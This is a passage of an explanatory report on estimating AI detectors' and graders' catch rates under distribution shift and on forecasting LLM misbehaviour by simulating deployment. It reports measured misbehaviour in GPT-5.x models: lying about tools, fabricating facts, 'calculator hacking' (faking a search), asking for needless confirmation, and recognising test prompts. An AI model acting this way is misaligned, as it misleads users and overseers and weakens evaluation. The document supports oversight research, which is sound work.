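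Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and predicted their accuracy on others, using the target labels only to score the predictions. The targets included blurred and noisy images, newly collected versions of old datasets, satellite photographs and online comments. ATC's predictions were off by an average of 0.8 points on natural variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 1.6 points on product reviews and about 7 points on online comments. Its errors were largest, averaging 7 to 18 points, when the target images showed subtypes missing from the training data.

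### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several classifiers instead of one. Earlier research had found that if one plots many classifiers' accuracy on a new dataset against their accuracy on the old one, the points often fall close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues noticed that for neural networks, the rate at which pairs agree with each other usually follows nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so it can be used to find the line:

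1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the old inputs and on the new ones.
2. Convert each rate with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Apply the line to each network's known accuracy: Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a dataset of small images, a was 0.857 and b was −0.205. The method therefore predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on the original images will have 88.6% on the new ones. A line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

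Across hundreds of networks, a refined version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven of the eight datasets where agreement followed a line, and about 5 points on two datasets where it didn't. A developer without labels can therefore get some warning of a bad prediction by checking whether agreement follows a line, which ATC doesn't offer. But on the eighth dataset, CIFAR-10.2, the average error was 3.9 points even though agreement followed a line almost perfectly. The slope for agreement was 0.84, while the slope for accuracy was 0.77.

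*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to classifiers built from large pretrained models. The method's relative error was about 2% on CIFAR-10.1 and 15% on corrupted ImageNet images, even though the researchers had left out corruptions for which agreement correlated poorly. ATC did slightly worse on both.

### A bound instead of a prediction

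A method's accuracy estimates can be fairly close on average and still be too high most of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that ATC overstated accuracy in 70% of their tests of ordinary classifiers. Like other earlier methods, it tended to overstate accuracy most when the true accuracy was lowest.

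They instead calculate an upper bound on a classifier's error rate. They train a second, simple classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the critic's rate of disagreement on the new inputs minus its rate on the old. Then

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + disagreement discrepancy + an allowance for sampling.

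If the classifier errs on 5% of old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old inputs and 20% of new ones, the bound on its error rate on new inputs is 22% (5% + 20% − 3%) plus the allowance. The bound holds if the classifier's error rate rises no more from old to new inputs than its disagreement with the critic does. This is plausible because Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic to make the rise in disagreement as large as possible, whereas the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. But the critic can represent only simple rules, and the true labels may follow a more complicated one.

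In tests on 11 image datasets, the main version of the bound held in 98.9% of cases for ordinary classifiers. It was cautious and differed from the true error rate by 15 points on average, compared with 7 for ATC. It held in only 75% of cases for classifiers trained to make old and new inputs look alike. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected the lower figure, because such training also makes it harder for a critic to disagree only on the new inputs.

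### From image classifiers to detectors

A detector is a classifier with two possible answers, so a developer could apply any of these methods to it. But the methods predict or bound its accuracy, which is a poor guide to the catch rate when errors are rare. If the catch rate of the company's detector fell from 90% to 45%, its accuracy would fall by only 0.5 percentage points, which is less than most of the average prediction errors above.

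The bound is even less informative here, because with the company's 5,500 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled answers, the sampling allowance alone is 4.1 points at 99% confidence. A detector that caught no errors and kept its 1% false alarm rate would be wrong about only 2.1% of answers, so the bound couldn't rule out a catch rate of zero.

The company could instead predict the error rate without a detector by applying ATC to the assistant's own confidence in its answers. This works only if the assistant's confidence falls when it makes more errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an Apple language model that runs on users' devices. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tried a range of other confidence measures on two language models and found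 that all were close to chance on long answers.

A model's average confidence can fall when its accuracy falls, but by too little. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer. Developers use such models to route requests or block harmful ones. Across 13 languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than on the same items in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A prediction based on average confidence would have missed about half of the drop in accuracy. At a confidence threshold where 95% of accepted answers were correct in English, only 90% were correct in Tamil.

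Simulating the new inputs might not have revealed the problem. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on items that people had translated, but by only 0.6 points on items that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model. The two groups contained different tasks and languages, but when the researchers compared human and machine translations of the same items, the models always scored higher on the machine translations.

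Performance at a fixed threshold can drop even if the detector hasn't got worse. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a gate that accepts answers above a certain confidence score. On familiar datasets, 95% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 88% on six new ones. But the accuracy of all answers, accepted or not, also fell from 81% to 65%. If the gate had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, this fall in overall accuracy would by itself have lowered the 95% to about 89%. Most of the drop from 95% to 88% therefore looks like a frequency shift, which the correction formula can handle.

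### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 100,000 answers say that customers have 30 days to return a product. These answers are correct, but the detector flags 10 of them by mistake. The company then shortens the period to 14 days but forgets to update the assistant and the detector. In the next batch, customers ask the same questions and get the same answers.

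| | 30 days is still correct | The period is now 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors | 1,124 | 2,124 |
| Errors flagged | 1,011 | 1,021 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 48% |

The questions, answers, flags and confidence scores are identical in the two columns. Any method that uses only these and the old labels must give the same result for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. More unlabelled data wouldn't help. The company can tell the two cases apart only with outside information, such as its own returns policy or a few freshly checked answers.

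Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs without assumptions that also determine their correct label probabilities. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

The choice of assumption also matters when the data have visibly changed. Suppose reviewers had labelled all of the company's original 100,000 answers, and the flag rate then rose from 2% to 4%. If only the frequency of errors changed, the error rate is now 3.4% and the catch rate is still 90%. If instead precision and the error rate among unflagged answers stayed the same, as under covariate shift with the flag as the only feature, the error rate is 2.1% and the catch rate is 95%. The new flag rate is equally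 consistent with both assumptions, so it can't show which one is correct.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves related results about training a classifier for new data without new labels. It considers three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some available classifier does well on both, and covariate shift holds. If either of the first two fails, the other two don't guarantee a good classifier. For example, *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that if no available classifier does well on both, the trained one can be wrong more than half the time, even with similar inputs and covariate shift. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of problems that look the same in the available data, although importance weighting greatly improves the classifier in one and makes it much worse in the other.

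### Which assumptions can a developer check?

Each method gives a valid answer if its assumption holds. Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is false, but can't show that it is true.

| Method | Assumption | What unlabelled data can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Outputs with the same features have the same error rate and catch rate as before | Kinds of output missing from the calibration set |
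| Correction formula | The catch rate and false alarm rate are unchanged | Some violations, such as a flag rate below the false alarm rate |
| ATC | The share of low-confidence outputs still equals the share of mistakes | Nothing directly |
| Agreement between models | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement | Whether agreement follows a line |
| Disagreement discrepancy | The truth is no less favourable than the critic | Signs in the critic's training that it is too simple |

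*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses a language-model judge to compare two models and states that the correction formula assumes the judge is equally accurate on both models' outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* leaves the transfer of a judge's rates between tasks to future work.

A detector that gives scores allows a further check on this assumption. If only the frequency of errors has changed, the correction formula should give the same error rate at every threshold. Suppose the company also measured its detector at a stricter threshold, where it catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 0.2% of correct answers. With an error rate of 1.12%, the detector should flag about 0.98% of the unchecked answers at that threshold. If it flags 1.5% instead, the formula gives an error rate of 1.9%. If sampling error can't explain the gap between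 the two estimates, at least one of the detector's rates has moved. But if the estimates agree, the company still can't rule out new errors that the detector scores like correct answers. The change in the returns period, for example, would leave both estimates unchanged.

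## How should new inputs be sampled and labelled?

Checking a random sample of the new answers by hand can reveal problems that unlabelled data can't. In the example where the company shortened its returns period, the number of wrong answers among the 98,000 unflagged ones rose from 113 to 1,103 without any change in the flags. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would contain about 11 wrong ones, so reviewers who knew the new period would almost certainly notice the problem.

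A developer who can label some of the target outputs doesn't need a catch rate from an older calibration set. The detector can still help to choose which outputs to check and make the estimate more precise.

### Checking flagged and unflagged answers separately

Suppose reviewers check all 2,000 flagged answers and find 1,011 errors. They then check a random 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged answers and find none. By the rule given earlier for perfect scores, at most about 3 in 1,000 unflagged answers are wrong, at 95% confidence, which means at most about 294 missed errors. The batch of 100,000 answers therefore contains at most about 1,305 errors, or about 1.3%.

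This limit doesn't depend on how the detector performed in the past. If the detector had gotten worse, reviewers would tend to find errors in the unflagged sample, and the limit would rise.

The next table shows how the limit depends on the number of unflagged answers checked. The last two columns assume that the detector missed 113 errors.

| Unflagged answers checked | Limit on the error rate if none are wrong | Errors expected in the sample | Limit if reviewers find about that many |
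|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.0% | 0.3 | 2.0% (none found) |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.2 | 1.5% (1 found) |
| 3,000 | 1.1% | 3.5 | 1.3% (3 found) |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 11.5 | 1.2% (12 found) |

The company could also check only some of the flags. If a is the share of errors in a random sample of flagged answers and b is the share in a random sample of unflagged ones, the estimated error rate is

θ = pa + (1 − p)b.

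With mₐ labels in the flagged group and m_b in the unflagged group, its variance is

p²a(1 − a)/mₐ + (1 − p)²b(1 − b)/m_b.

The estimate is most precise if the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's size times √[a(1 − a)] or √[b(1 − b)]. If the company labels 3,000 answers, this means about 700 flagged and 2,300 unflagged ones. The standard error is then 0.08 points, compared with 0.11 if reviewers check all 2,000 flagged answers and 1,000 unflagged ones. Choosing all 3,000 at random from the whole batch would give 0.19 points, and matching 0.08 would take nearly 18,000 random labels.

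### Sampling by the detector's score

Many detectors give a score, and errors that score just below the threshold are usually more common than errors with very low scores. Suppose 8,000 of the unflagged answers score just below the threshold and contain 90 of the 113 missed errors, while the other 90,000 contain 23. With 1,000 labels, the same allocation rule assigns about 370 to the answers near the threshold and 630 to the rest. This reduces the standard error of the estimated number of missed errors from 105 to 72. Without splitting the unflagged answers by score, the same reduction would take about twice as many labels.

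But this design gives a weaker guarantee about errors that the detector scores like correct answers. If reviewers find nothing wrong in the 630 low-scoring answers, that group could still contain up to about 430 errors. A clean random sample of 1,000 would limit the missed errors in both groups together to 294. A developer who is mainly worried about new error types should therefore spread the labels more evenly. If the sample left out the low-scoring answers, it would put no limit on the errors among them.

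### When reviewers miss the same errors

The limit of 294 missed errors assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. If they recognise only a share s of the errors the detector missed, the limit becomes 294 / s. The limit on the company's error rate then rises from 1.3% to 1.6% if s is 50%, and to 4.0% if s is 10%. If reviewers can't recognise any of these errors, a clean sample is no evidence that the detector missed few of them. Because reviewers and detectors tend to miss the same errors, s can be low even for reviewers who recognise most errors overall.

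The risk is greater when a language model does the labelling. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examines automated judges of coding agents. Human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories used to test judgements of code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper calls this "a real weakness". All its agents and judges also came from one model family, so a fault common to that family could affect both the judges and the labels they are compared with.

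Reviewers can avoid some shared mistakes by using evidence that the detector didn't have, such as the current returns policy or a log of sent emails. The company could also ask an expert to recheck a random subset of the answers that reviewers passed. If the expert rechecks 300 of the 1,000 and finds no errors, the expert's work alone puts an upper limit of about 980 on the number of missed errors. Any tighter limit depends on the ordinary reviewers.

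### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes a developer already has labels for a random sample of the whole batch, without separate samples of flagged and unflagged outputs. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines those labels with the detector's verdicts on everything else. In the notation used here, the estimate is

flag rate on the unlabelled outputs + (error rate in the labelled sample − flag rate in the labelled sample).

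The part in brackets measures how far the flag rate is from the error rate in the labelled sample, and corrects for the difference. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for any sample size and any detector, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the target outputs.

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random answers from the company's batch and find 14 errors, and the detector flags 26 of the 1,000. It flags 2.0% of the other 99,000. The labels alone give an error rate of 1.4%, and PPI gives

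2.0% + (1.4% − 2.6%) = 0.8%.

The true rate is 1.12%, so PPI overcorrected. The labelled sample contained six more flags than expected, and PPI subtracted one error for each. But only about half of the company's flags are real errors, so six extra flags suggest about three extra errors.

A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ:

error rate in the labelled sample + λ(flag rate on the unlabelled outputs − flag rate in the labelled sample).

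Setting λ = 0 gives the estimate from the labels alone, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. When there are many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones, the best λ is approximately the detector's precision minus the error rate among unflagged outputs. For the company, that is about 0.5, so the estimate is 1.4% + 0.5 × (2.0% − 2.6%), or 1.1%. In practice, the company would estimate λ from the same labelled sample.

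Chen and colleagues give variance formulas for these estimators. The table shows the results of applying them to 1,000 labels from the company's batch and includes the two-group audit for comparison.

| Use of 1,000 target labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.33 points |
| Correction formula, with rates from the labelled answers | 0.37 points |
| PPI | 0.33 points |
| PPI++ | 0.25 points |
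| About 230 flagged and 770 unflagged answers | 0.14 points |

Ordinary PPI doesn't help here because the detector makes about as many mistakes as the assistant does. The two-group audit is the most precise because it uses the flags to choose which answers to label, while the other methods use them only after labelling. The 770 unflagged answers would contain only about one missed error on average, so the company should use exact limits, like those in the first table, rather than the estimate plus or minus two standard errors.

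### When is it better to ignore the detector?

Lee and colleagues ask how best to use a fixed number of human labels. A developer could use them to measure a judge's error rates and then correct the judge's verdicts on a very large set of outputs, or could estimate the outputs' error rate from the labels alone.

If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs, it has to be more than 85.4% accurate for the correction formula to have a lower variance than labels alone. Even then, it helps only if the error rate isn't too close to zero or 100%:

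| Accuracy of the judge on both kinds of output | Error rates at which the corrected verdicts are more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

By the same calculation, the company's detector would help at error rates between 1.4% and 88%. The assistant's error rate is 1.12%, so an estimate from 1,000 random labels is slightly more precise without the detector, as in the previous table.

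Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges, using comparisons between the chatbot Alpaca-13B and various others. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so when estimating how often people preferred GPT-4's answers. The result therefore depends on the task as well as the judge. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so even an excellent judge can't match every vote.

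The 85% threshold applies to the correction formula, not to PPI++. Let ρ be the correlation between flags and errors, so that

ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)],

where J is Youden's J. It follows from the variance formulas that, with an unlimited supply of unlabelled outputs, the correction formula has (1 − ρ²) / ρ² times the variance of labels alone. PPI++ has 1 − ρ² times that variance. The correction formula therefore helps only if ρ² is above one-half, while in large samples PPI++ helps whenever ρ isn't zero.

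For example, suppose half of the outputs are wrong and a judge is 80% accurate on both kinds, so ρ² is 0.36. The correction formula increases the variance by 78%, while PPI++ reduces it by 36%. A judge no better than chance adds nothing to either method, but PPI++ can still use the labels alone. This is why PPI++ degrades more gradually as J falls, as Fiedler found.

The comparison also assumes that every label comes from the target population. If the developer has no labels from that population, labels alone can't give a valid estimate for it, and the correction formula may be the only option.

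### Simulating a deployment before release

Before releasing a new model, a developer has no real conversations with it to sample, but can have it answer real messages that users sent to an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test how well this predicts misbehaviour. They draw the messages at random from recent conversations and forecast the rate of each known type of misbehaviour as the share of new responses that automated graders mark as showing it. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

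The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test was a set of forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They revised these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15.

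The correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasts than it seems, because some types of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Doubling all the forecasts wouldn't change the correlation. The 20 rates published for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the assumption that rates would not change from GPT-5.2. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 types, but not better overall (p = 0.66). They did better on types whose rates changed substantially, coming closer to the result for eight of the 11 types that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

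The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's measured rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

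In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The measured rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast and just over three times GPT-5.2's rate.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, the same kind of check as in the GPT-5.5 card. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software they used to generate responses and the software that serves ChatGPT.

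Agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files, websites and other things that change. In a separate test, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent. They had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, with access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of similar tool calls. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the imitating model didn't have that access, the figure was 11.6%.

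The main forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, leaving out business accounts, requests from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, among other things. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate also varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. An audit of one week's outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the next month's misbehaviour rates.

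### The same graders before and after release

The comparison tests whether simulated responses resemble real ones, but not whether the grader is right, because GPT-5 Thinking graded both. Suppose a model deceives users in 100 of every 100,000 responses and the grader catches a fifth of these cases. The forecast and the measured rate would both be about 20 per 100,000, so the forecast would look accurate. A type of deception that the grader never catches would be missing from both figures.

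OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but people would need to label unflagged responses from these conversations to put an upper limit on the number of missed cases. This is a lot of work when the misbehaviour is rare. Even if reviewers found nothing wrong in 30,000 random responses, the true rate could still be as high as 10 in 100,000, which is more than the measured rate of several types of misbehaviour in the study.

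The search for new types of misbehaviour also depends on an assumed catch rate. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. A type at that rate would occur about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their automated search would find any type that occurred at least ten times, and it found no new types. Their only evidence for the search's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. They call this evidence limited because it concerns only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

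### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final response to about 100,000 of them.

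The estimates gave a rough idea of the real rates. Their correlation with those rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the rate measured in real use. In a comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. In 64% of cases, the WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

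The estimates were much worse for six types of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or finished work. Errors for these types were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat has few conversations of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. They warn that this judge may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 instead hardly changed the models' ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared preference. Labels from people, or from another company's model, would be a stronger check.

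### Deliberately difficult prompts

Developers also test models on prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. A model's error rate on such prompts can be hundreds of times its rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its difficult prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy in 21% of its responses to those prompts. Its estimated rate on a representative sample of real messages was 0.047%, and Williams and colleagues measured 0.063% after release.

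Difficult prompts can also give the wrong order when policies are ranked by how often a model breaks them. GPT-5.4 broke the harassment policy three times as often as the sexual content policy on the difficult prompts, but in real use it broke the sexual content policy more often. Difficult prompts don't reliably show whether a problem is getting better or worse, either. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in seven cases, and the simulations did so in 12.

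Models can often identify test prompts, which may change how they behave. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for several conventional test sets. OpenAI's difficult prompts come from real conversations, so they may be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Difficult prompts are more likely to reveal it, but the developer can't use them to estimate how often it occurs without knowing how much choosing those prompts raised its likelihood. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as the company does when it checks a larger share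 of flagged answers than of unflagged ones.
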